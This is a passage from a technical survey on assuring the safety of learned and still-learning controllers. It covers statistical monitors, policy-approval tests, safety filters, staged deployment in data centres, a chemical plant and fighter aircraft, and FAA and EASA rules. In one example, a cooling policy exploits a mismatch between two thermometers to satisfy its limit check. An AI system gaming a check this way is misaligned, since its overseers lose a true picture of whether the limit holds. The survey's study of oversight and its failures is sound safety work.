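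With $\alpha=0.05$, the alarm level is 20. Suppose $B$ starts at 0.1 and worn brakes make it rise by 0.02 per step. With a stake of 5, the score grows by 10% per step and reaches 20 after 32 steps, when $B$ is 0.74. With a stake of 2, the score would take 77 steps to reach 20, but $B$ reaches 1 after 45. The monitor adapts the stake to the increases and decreases seen so far.

An alarm is evidence that the certificate's condition has failed, not a prediction of an accident. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the condition holds, because the guarantee covers only false alarms and the monitor checks only the states the plant visits. The false-alarm limit applies to each episode, so even with a valid certificate, the monitor could raise an average of up to five false alarms per 100 episodes. In a test on a learned robot policy, Cao and colleagues linked the alarm to a predefined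 intervention. This reduced the number of unsafe runs and took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

### What has to be proved again

A proof holds only while everything it depends on stays the same. The table applies when the certificate is a control barrier function, which requires only that a safe action exists in each state.

| Change | Input–output property | Closed-loop safety | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
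| Policy, without a filter | Prove again | Prove again | Still valid |
| Policy, behind a filter proved safe for any policy | Prove again if needed | Still valid | Still valid |
| Filter | Still valid | Prove again | Still valid |
| Plant model | Still valid | Prove again | Prove again |

A certificate for one policy, such as the function $B$ in the statistical monitor, needs a new proof whenever that policy changes. When the filter changes, engineers have to show that it passes only permitted actions, that a permitted action always exists, and that the filter runs often enough.

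A change to the plant model doesn't always require a new proof. If engineers proved safety for every braking rate between 4 and 5 m/s² and later measure a range of 4.2–4.8 m/s², the old proof still applies, but it wouldn't cover a measured rate of 3.8 m/s². An input–output property of the network, such as a guarantee that it commands braking at 2 m/s² for certain inputs, remains true in either case, but that much braking may no longer be enough for safety.

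These rules are hard to follow when a controller keeps learning in service, because every update produces a new policy to verify. Bak and Tran's proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors, whereas a policy may update every second. Local changes take less computation to check. ReachECO, for example, resumes verification from the earliest step that a repair could affect. But an ordinary learning update can change the network's output in every state, so engineers must either hold back each update until the verifier has finished or verify the filter once and let the policy behind it change.

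## Statistical tests for approving a new policy

When a proof is infeasible or would take too long to repeat, engineers can approve a new policy based on tests. They may test whether it fails rarely enough, or whether it performs at least as well as the policy already in service. Testing whether failures are rare enough usually takes far more data than comparing the two policies.

### Testing without a failure

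Suppose a policy crashes the vehicle with probability $p$ on each trip, and trips are independent. The probability of $n$ trips without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ crash-free trips, engineers can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of $p$ that would make this probability less than 5%. This leaves approximately

$$p\le\frac{3}{n}.$$

A record of 3,000 crash-free trips puts an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the crash rate per trip. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes about three billion crash-free trips, which a fleet of 1,000 vehicles making ten trips a day each would need about 820 years to complete. If one crash occurs in $n$ trips, the bound rises from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$.

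The test trips must also resemble those in service, since trips on dry roads provide little evidence about safety on wet ones. Strictly, the count restarts whenever the policy changes, so a policy that learns every day never accumulates a long record. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves that finite testing cannot limit the harm from a controller whose behavior changes after certification, so monitoring has to continue in service.

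Hoeffding's inequality is a more general tool, which applies to the average of any independent measurements between 0 and 1. The probability that the true mean exceeds the observed average by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% bound is

$$p\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}\approx\frac{1.22}{\sqrt n}.$$

This bound shrinks much more slowly because the inequality allows for the widest possible variation in the measurements, even though rare failures produce little variation.

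| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials, direct calculation | Failure-free trials, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion billion |

### A proposed certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a statistical certificate for neural networks that requires no access to their internals. A regulator sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. The developer then applies random disturbances to a sample of images. For each image, a tool called RoMA records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer under each disturbance, fits a normal distribution to these values, and calculates how often a disturbance would cause an error. A companion tool averages the results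 over all images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

Their example is an automatic braking system with a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per operating hour. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for a threshold of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence, which gives about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images. Testing that many would take 73,000 years at a million images per second. The limit is per hour, but the test estimates a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the permitted failure rate per image could be even lower than $10^{-9}$.

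Fitting a normal distribution doesn't solve the problem. A probability of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to values six standard deviations from the mean, but a sample of 1,000 seldom contains any beyond 3.5. A normality test therefore checks the shape of the distribution only where there are data. In a language-model test where researchers could count errors exactly, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That difference of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the permitted failure rate of $10^{-9}$.

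Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative, that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures, and that the certificate no longer holds if conditions move outside the tested range. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave a full test on a deployed system to future work. The framework therefore doesn't make a one-in-a-billion certificate practical, but about 2.3 million images would be enough for a limit of 1 in 1,000. Whatever the limit, it is useful to require a regulator to state the acceptable failure rate before testing.

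### Testing whether a new policy is better

Suppose each trip earns a return between 0 and 1, and the current policy, or *baseline*, averages 0.50. In a trial of $n$ trips, a candidate averages $\bar R=0.52$ with a standard deviation of $s=0.20$. If the average is approximately normal, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the candidate's true mean is

$$L=\bar R-1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 400 trips, $L$ is about 0.504, so the candidate passes. With 100 trips, $L$ is about 0.487, so it fails and the baseline stays in service. With these figures, the candidate would need at least 271 trips to pass.

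Failing the test doesn't show that the candidate is worse. Even if its true mean is 0.52, it would fail a 400-trip trial about 36% of the time by chance. Reducing that failure rate to 10% takes about 860 trips.

The test also measures only average performance, so a candidate that crashes on 2% of trips could still pass by scoring slightly higher on the rest. If a safety filter with a fixed envelope prevents the crashes, a wrong approval only reduces performance, and an error rate of 5% may be acceptable. Without a filter, a wrongly approved policy could crash.

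### Using records of the old policy

A candidate that has never run has no returns of its own. *Importance sampling* estimates its performance from records of the old policy, giving more weight to trips on which the old policy happened to act as the candidate would. The estimate from $n$ recorded trips is

$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

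where $R_i$ is the return of trip $i$, and each fraction compares how likely the two policies were to choose the recorded action.

Suppose the vehicle makes one decision per trip, and the old policy brakes late 20% of the time while the candidate would brake late 60% of the time. A recorded trip with late braking has weight $0.6/0.2=3$, and one with early braking has weight $0.4/0.8=0.5$. If late braking earns 0.54 on average and early braking 0.49, the old policy averages 0.50. The weighted average is $0.2\times3\times0.54+0.8\times0.5\times0.49=0.52$, which is what the candidate would earn.

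Weighting makes the data noisier. If returns vary with a standard deviation of 0.20 for each kind of braking, the weighted returns have a standard deviation of about 0.62. The candidate then needs about 2,600 recorded trips to pass, compared with 271 if it drove the trips itself.

The problem grows quickly with the number of decisions, because their ratios multiply. With ten such decisions per trip, a trip that brakes late every time has a weight of 59,049, but the old policy produces only one such trip in ten million. *CoinDICE* (2020) calls the resulting variance the primary challenge for such methods. Most sets of records contain none of the rare trips with huge weights, so the estimated return is usually too low and good candidates fail. If the estimate is of a harm, such as the number of crashes, the missing trips can make a dangerous candidate look safe.

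The old policy must also have taken the relevant actions. If it never brakes late, its records contain no evidence of what late braking does. An operator with a completely predictable controller would have to vary the controller's actions deliberately, which is safe only inside a validated envelope.

Two methods reduce the noise. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of $n$. This adds a small bias but greatly reduces variance. A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct the model's errors. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), doubly robust estimates led to much larger improvements than ordinary importance sampling on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth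 to climb a hill. Ordinary importance sampling could not approve candidates that differed too much from the old policy.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn such estimates into an approval procedure with a chosen error rate $\delta$:

1. Set aside four-fifths of the records for the test.
2. Search the remaining fifth for a single candidate that should perform well and pass.
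3. Use the test records to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return.
4. Approve the candidate if the bound reaches the baseline. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

The probability of approving a policy worse than the baseline is at most $\delta$ for any search method, because the search does not use the test records to choose the candidate.

The guarantee is exact only with a bound designed for occasional very large weights. This bound makes no false assumptions, but it is conservative. Thomas and colleagues also tried a t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed, and a bootstrap, which resamples the records 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies. They call these versions "semi-safe" because their true error rate can exceed $\delta$.

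On Mountain Car, the test with the strict bound could approve an improvement after 900 recorded episodes, or after 400 when the search included a guard against overfitting. The bootstrap version needed as few as 50. With $\delta=5\%$, no version approved a bad policy in a simple grid task or in an advertising task based on a large company's data, and fewer than 0.6% of approvals were wrong on Mountain Car. These error rates are far below 5%, so the tests were stricter than they had to be and probably rejected some good candidates. The guarantee holds only if the plant still behaves as it did when the operator collected the records.

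### Seldonian algorithms

An average return can rise while some particular harm becomes more common. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to separate limits on harm. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(\text{solution})\le0\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

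The user defines $g$, which is positive when the solution causes more of the undesirable behaviour than the user allows. The probability refers to the data from which the algorithm learns, so with $\delta=5\%$, at most 5% of possible data sets lead it to return an unacceptable solution. A method that relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as exact normality, is called quasi-Seldonian.

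In one experiment, algorithms predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades relative to women's by about 0.27 grade points. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the gap to 0.03 or less, but their overall prediction errors were slightly larger.

The experiment closest to plant control adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, the policy calculates

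$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{blood glucose}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}.$$

The settings $CF=12.5$ and $CR=10$ are nearly optimal for this patient. They give 10 units of insulin for a blood sugar reading 50 mg/dL above target and a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate. For the same reading and meal, $CF=10$ and $CR=8.5$ give 12.1 units, and these settings often caused dangerously low blood sugar.

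A physician fixes a permitted range for $CF$ and $CR$, which works like a small validated envelope. The old policy picks random values from this range each day. Each of 27 candidates picks from a different quarter of the range, so the test can essentially average the results from days when the old policy's values fell in that quarter. This avoids the product of many weights that makes longer sequences difficult. The algorithm approves a candidate only if the test shows with sufficient confidence that the candidate would not increase low blood sugar.

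In 200 repetitions, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never approved a change that made low blood sugar more common. By the $3/n$ rule, its error rate in this simulation is below 1.5%, within the 5% limit. A comparison algorithm without the constraint often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an acceptable change after a month of data and always did after about 180 days.

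The extra caution caused little delay. The comparison algorithm needed about 75 days of data before 95% of its changes were safe, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to approve changes frequently at about the same time. But the quasi-Seldonian algorithm's constraint is relative to the old policy and concerns an average, so if the old policy already causes low blood sugar every week, an approved policy may do so as well.

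### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

A candidate policy can also stay close to the old policy where there are few records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a version of this idea called *SPIBB*, which counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action in that state.

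Suppose in some state the old policy brakes fully with probability 0.5, brakes gently with probability 0.3 and coasts with probability 0.2. If the records contain only three examples of coasting and the threshold is 10, coasting keeps its probability of 0.2. The remaining 0.8 goes to whichever kind of braking earned more reward.

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 25-state grid where the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions, ordinary learning from records improved the average score but fairly often produced disastrous policies, even with large data sets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that the learner estimated their value from one or two lucky examples. In the worst 1% of runs, SPIBB matched or beat the old policy, except with very small data sets and a low threshold, when it did slightly worse. In a helicopter navigation task,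 a neural network trained without SPIBB did worse than the old policy on average. One trained with SPIBB did better than the old policy on average and, with a threshold of at least 8, in the worst tenth of runs.

The theoretical guarantee requires far more data than these experiments used. For the grid, suppose the gain predicted from the records is 0.2, the largest possible. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the true score falls by no more than 0.1 would still require a threshold of about 3.6 million examples of each action in each state. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 or 20, so the theorem does not cover their good results, which are evidence only about the tasks tested.

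Later work tries to reduce the data requirement or extend the guarantee. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) exploits known structure in the problem, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the method with a shield. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note that existing guarantees mostly cover small problems with fixed data, and they develop a version for neural networks that keep learning. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoid counting examples by deferring to the old policy where several nearly optimal candidates disagree.

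### When many candidates take the test

A 5% error rate applies to one test. If 10 candidates are no better than the baseline and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. With 50 such candidates, it is about 92%. A learning system that proposes a new policy every week would need about 50 tests in a year.

The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed error probability among the tests. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one wrong approval is at most the sum of the tests' error rates, even if the tests are not independent. With 50 tests, an error rate of 0.1% each keeps this probability at or below 5%. The insulin experiment divided 5% this way among 27 candidates and the baseline. The last column of the table uses the earlier figures, where the candidate averages 0.52 and the baseline 0.50.

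| Candidates | Chance that a bad one passes, testing each at 5% | Error rate per test for a 5% total | Trips needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 271 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 664 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.1% | 955 |

Testing 50 candidates therefore takes only about 3.5 times as many trips per candidate as testing one. *CSPI-MT* (2024) tests several candidates with confidence bounds that hold for all of them at once.

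If nobody knows how many updates there will be, each test can use a smaller share of the error budget than the one before. If test number $k$ has an error rate of $5\%/(k(k+1))$, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%. The fiftieth test would then need about 1,700 trips.

The error from repeated tests is easy to underestimate. The 2015 paper on high-confidence policy improvement stated that the probability of approving at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. For 20 rounds at $\delta = 5\%$, the bound rises from 10% to 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Levy and Perl's proposed certificate has a similar weakness, because they suggest that developers retrain a network that fails and test it again. Each new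 attempt has to count against the error budget, and developers need new test images if they used the old ones to guide retraining.

Small losses can also accumulate even when every test is correct. If each update may be up to 0.01 worse than the policy it replaces, ten updates could lower the return from 0.50 to 0.40. Drug regulators call this "bio-creep", and *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that it was common in simulations of simple approval rules. Comparing every candidate with the original baseline as well as the current policy would prevent this decline.

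## How authority was extended step by step in aircraft and industrial plants

A policy that has passed a proof or a statistical test still has to control the real plant for the first time. Operators usually extend its authority in stages, so that early mistakes cost little. The details differ between industries, but most projects follow some version of this order:

| Stage | What the policy does | Evidence for moving up |
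|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Controls a model of the plant | It does the task and keeps the constraints in all modelled conditions |
| Hardware tests | Sends commands to real equipment on the ground or at small scale | Timing, connections and the fallback work |
| Running without acting | Computes actions from live data, which nobody executes | Experts find the actions sensible and within limits |
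| Advice | Proposes actions to an operator, who decides | The accepted proposals improve performance |
| Limited authority | Acts within a narrowed envelope, with a fallback or a person ready to take over | Takeovers are rare and engineers can explain each one |
| Full authority | Acts across the whole approved envelope with nobody standing by | Monitoring continues to find no breaches |

Running a policy in the background without letting it act is safe, but engineers can't observe where its actions would lead. Suppose a driver approaching the wall at 20 m/s brakes 60 m away, when the policy would still coast. The log records the disagreement, but engineers can't tell from it whether the policy would have braked by 40 m, because the driver has already slowed the vehicle.

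Engineers can also test a safeguard before giving it any control. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe an earlier test of automatic formation flying in which the collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have taken over. The safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding the other aircraft. Such a record lets engineers count false alarms before the system can interrupt a flight.

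A system typically moves down a stage automatically when it breaches a limit or fails to produce an action, and moves back up only when a person decides it should.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to carry out each recommendation. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the resulting savings in cooling energy at around 40%, the figure DeepMind had announced. Because managers had accepted the recommendations that produced them, the savings are weak evidence about what the system would have done alone.

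*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the system's recommendations too laborious to carry out and asked whether it could achieve similar energy savings without manual work. By August 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded any action that it had low confidence in or that broke the operators' safety constraints, then sent the best remaining action to the data centre. The local control system checked that action against its own constraints before executing it.

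Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than it might have used, giving up some savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The data-centre operators defined the constraints, and Gamble and Gao mention no outside validation. If the system broke a constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the ordinary rule-based controls at any time. Gamble and Gao do not say how often either happened.

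The system kept learning during nine months of direct control. Its energy savings per unit of cooling, relative to historical use, rose from 12% to about 30%, while its training data grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million examples. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the extra data, but their graph has no comparison group, so weather or software changes could explain part of it. All of the evidence comes from Google and DeepMind.

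*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been ordinary predictive control. A later paper by DeepMind, Google and their partner Trane Technologies describes a similar algorithm as reinforcement learning. That algorithm predicts the consequences of each action over a fixed period and picks the best action, so it also resembles predictive control.

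### Cooling two commercial sites

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest public account of a policy learning while in operation. The trials, run with Trane, a provider of building-management systems, took place at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The policy controlled the chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air. It chose up to 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use.

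The envelope had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements such as the temperature of the supplied water. The policy could satisfy the first group with certainty by never proposing a forbidden setting. The measurements also depended on the weather and on how the plant responded, so Luo and colleagues considered guarantees impossible there and allowed small violations. Every five minutes the program

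1. generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the action constraints;
2. used ten neural networks to predict energy use and each constrained measurement over the next 15 minutes;
3. removed every combination for which the average prediction plus one standard deviation of the ten predictions exceeded a limit;
4. chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty.

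Suppose the water may not exceed 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F. With a standard deviation of 0.3°F the combination passes, and with 0.5°F it fails. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with the predicted standard deviation, a combination that only just passed would still break the limit about 16% of the time. The measurement limits were therefore soft constraints.

In 5% of steps, about 14 times a day, the program explored instead, favouring promising combinations on which the networks disagreed. These combinations also had to pass the filter in step 3.

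Trane and the facility managers drew up the constraints with the developers. They had never had to state them so precisely, and the first versions contained mistakes. Some constraints conflicted, which left the policy with no permitted action. Others prohibited settings that the existing rule-based controller was using. The team relaxed constraints as it found these problems, so it was still correcting the envelope after the policy had started to act. But people had to agree to each change, and the policy could not widen its own limits.

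The networks were retrained every day on the data collected so far. Before deploying a new model, the developers checked that its predictions responded correctly to changes in the settings, such as a chiller temperature half a degree higher. Early models failed because their predictions did not respond to the settings, many of which the rule-based controller had hardly varied. The developers solved this by limiting the inputs for each group of predictions to the settings that directly affected it and a few relevant measurements. The networks still failed to learn some relationships, such as how the number of running water pumps affected energy use. The developers then trained only on data from the learning policy, although the rule-based controller had supplied about ten times as much.

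An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the policy's actions. If the policy broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or found no permitted action, the rule-based controller took over until someone flipped the switch again. Luo and colleagues mention such takeovers but do not count them. They report that the policy satisfied the measurement constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller. Both controllers broke some limits that turned out to be too tight.

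The learning policy and the rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The analysis excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The policy cut energy use by about 9% at the university and 13% at the commercial complex, with smaller savings when the weather was hot and demand was high. This is better evidence than Google's graph, because both controllers faced similar conditions and engineers had tuned the rule-based one beforehand. However, the developers and Trane ran the trials and wrote the paper, and the 2026 survey describes the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

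One of the policy's successes also shows a weakness in such limits. A chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one used to check the 45°F limit, and the policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which kept the water at 45°F according to the second thermometer. If the second thermometer had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm and the check would not have detected it.

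### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, distinguishes three roles for AI in a plant. The AI can suggest target values to operators, enter them into existing controllers, or operate the equipment directly. In early 2022 a reinforcement-learning policy took the third role at a JSR chemical plant, where it operated the valves of a distillation column that separates two substances with similar boiling points. Operators had been setting these valves by hand because conventional controllers could not control the column adequately.

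Yokogawa had tried the algorithm on a laboratory rig with three water tanks in 2019 and on a simulation of an entire plant in 2020. For the JSR column, the policy learned in a simulator built from the plant's design data. The companies then ran it on past operating data, including periods with problems, and on live data. They checked that it was stable and asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. The project took 18 months, and the policy controlled the column for the last 35 days.

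JSR assessed the safety of the arrangement, and Yokogawa built the AI system. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, and the companies prepared a response in case the AI system malfunctioned. Neither company published the policy's exact operating limits. Operators monitored the column during the 840 hours of control and had essentially no need to intervene. The products met the required standards.

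The test resumed after a scheduled shutdown and had lasted almost a year when the two companies announced the policy's formal adoption in March 2023. By then the plant belonged to ENEOS Materials, which had taken over that part of JSR. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the policy used 40% less steam than manual control and remained stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The same control model stayed in use after the company modified the plant during the shutdown, which suggests that the policy was frozen.

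Yokogawa says that no problems occurred. If the days are independent and the plant does not change, the $3/n$ rule from the previous section applies. At 95% confidence, 35 days without a problem rule out more than about one problem every 12 days, and about 350 days rule out more than three a year. This is useful evidence about product quality but weak evidence about rare accidents, which the interlocks still have to prevent. The announcements come from the supplier and its customer, with no independent evaluation, and do not include how often the interlocks acted.

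### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the aircraft confines experiments to a region smaller than an F-16's full operating envelope, which leaves a safety pilot room to recover. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, a system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when AI policies began flying the aircraft.

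The US defence research agency DARPA used the aircraft to test AI in dogfights (close-range air combat). Its agents learned from billions of simulated engagements. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) notes that early simulations had no rule against exceeding the F-16's structural limits. The developers added such rules shortly before live flights, and the school let the AI fly only after it had shown that it could routinely fly safely.

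DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022, against simulated opponents. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first, but the X-62A was available, so it skipped that stage and saved a year or more. The flights produced no major problems but showed some differences from simulation. For example, Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, reports that pilots found the company's agent closed in too aggressively before firing, so engineers added an approach limit to its training.

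In 2023 the agents flew against a human-piloted F-16. They began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart, and a safety pilot would have had almost no time to correct a mistake.

According to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, engineers switched algorithms on the aircraft in minutes in December 2022 and could fly an updated agent within hours of the previous flight. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the team retrained agents daily. These accounts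 describe updates only between flights, so the policy appears to have been frozen during each flight.

An official quoted by Edwards credited the safety trips for this pace. The trips and the safety pilot stayed the same whichever agent was flying. The school's chief test pilot told The Air Current that no AI test carried more risk than normal F-16 flying.

Kohler also reports that pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and The Debrief quotes the school's commandant as saying that the agents broke none of the training rules. Neither statement covers how often the automatic trips acted, or how often pilots took over in earlier flights. The number of trips would help show how much the agents' safety record depended on the safeguards. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the military withheld the dogfight results as classified, so the public record shows faster testing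 but not how well the agents fought.

Later flights tested a safeguard directly. In September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to push the X-62A past its limits while a safety filter called Guardrails corrected the commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it gradually mixes the pilot's command $a_\pi$ with that of a backup manoeuvre, $a_b$:

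$$a=(1-\lambda)\,a_\pi+\lambda\,a_b,\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}.$$

The margin $h$ comes from simulating the backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. The parameter $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the filter begins to act. The weight $\lambda$ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot has control, and reaches 1 at the edge of the envelope, where the filter applies only the backup command.

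Over five flights and 14 tests, the aircraft stayed above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and outside a prohibited area. It exceeded its 4 g load limit by a fraction of a g, because the filter capped the commanded load and the real aircraft overshot the command more than the model predicted. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but the overshoots were violations under a strict definition of a hard constraint. A slightly lower cap could have prevented them. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the filter began to act well before the aircraft reached the floor. The filter's own developers reported these results, which concern a human pilot's commands rather than those of a learned policy.

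The X-62 VISTA is still used for AI tests. *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, February 2026) reported Lockheed Martin's claim that engineers could test an update in hours and load it onto the aircraft in the field.

### An AI agent flies a standard F-16

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that X-62A tests leave out real sensors and uncooperative opponents. The Air Force and DARPA are adapting standard F-16s in a programme called VENOM, partly so that tests can include real sensors. An Air Force account, *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (DVIDS, 2026), describes simulations from 2024 onwards and months of ground tests. Pilots flew the modified aircraft in June 2026 to check that the new equipment worked safely, and an AI agent controlled one in flight in July.

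A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. According to DARPA (2026), the modification leaves the jet's core software unchanged, which helps preserve a known way of flying the aircraft if the agent fails. DARPA's announcement does not describe the agent's permitted envelope, who validated it, or any automatic monitor like the X-62A's safety trips. It also does not report how many times pilots took over or whether the agent learns between flights. The programme has so far gained a way to test agents on ordinary fighters with operational sensors, and the evidence for that comes from the two organisations that run it.

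DARPA's programme manager said that many hard questions remain about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat. The next flights will involve several agents at once, and the longer-term aim is for human pilots to direct teams of uncrewed aircraft. Those aircraft will have no safety pilot on board, so an automatic system or a remote operator will have to do that job.

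## What regulators require of frozen and still-learning systems

Engineers could load a retrained agent onto the X-62A within hours because it is a test aircraft with a safety pilot. A product that carries passengers or treats patients needs a regulator's approval before it enters service, and usually again after a significant change. A policy that learns in service may change every day, so its regulator must decide whether to approve one version of the policy, one version plus a set of permitted changes, or the policy's learning procedure.

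### Learned and learning AI in American aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a frozen policy "learned AI" and a policy that learns in service "learning AI". The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* avoids the terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the internet. For safety purposes, the FAA distinguishes algorithms that the designer controls directly from algorithms that adapt in operation.

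The developer of learned AI has to show before it enters service that it is safe in all the conditions it will meet during its life. The aircraft's ordinary safety programme then monitors it. The developer may record flight data and use them to train a better version, but has to repeat the safety assurance for every new version, which limits how often it can release updates. If assurance takes three months, a developer who works on one version at a time can release four a year, even if flights supply enough data for one a week. The FAA therefore wants assurance methods that scale the work to the revision.

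Even a frozen network does not fit well with existing guidance for aircraft software. Engineers normally derive each detailed requirement from a more general one and can trace a piece of code to the reason for it. In a neural network, the most detailed requirements are the weights themselves, and nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement such as "stop before the wall". The FAA expects its general regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require only that a system perform its function and that the designer reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. It says its detailed guidance on software and complex hardware is not adequate.

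Nobody can qualify every version of an AI system that keeps learning, so the assurance has to address the learning itself. The FAA describes building the assurance into the operating environment or making it part of the learning process. A fixed safety filter could arguably do the first, and an automatic test that every update must pass could do the second. For now, the FAA treats learning systems as a research topic. It warns that they may learn something inaccurate, or something true only in unusual conditions, and so become less safe than they were at approval. They may need new regulations that require active monitoring or repeated certification.

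The roadmap also makes the designer responsible for whether a system meets its requirements, however it acquired its behaviour. A designer can accept that responsibility more easily for a version that engineers have tested than for behaviour a policy may learn later. The FAA plans to gain experience where failures do the least harm, for example on experimental aircraft and small drones, and to agree on the details of early applications project by project.

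### European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes concept papers, which describe what it is likely to expect from applicants, and separately proposes binding rules. EASA (2026) sorts systems by how much people are involved. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

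EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, gives guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It covers models that stay frozen after approval and excludes learning in service.

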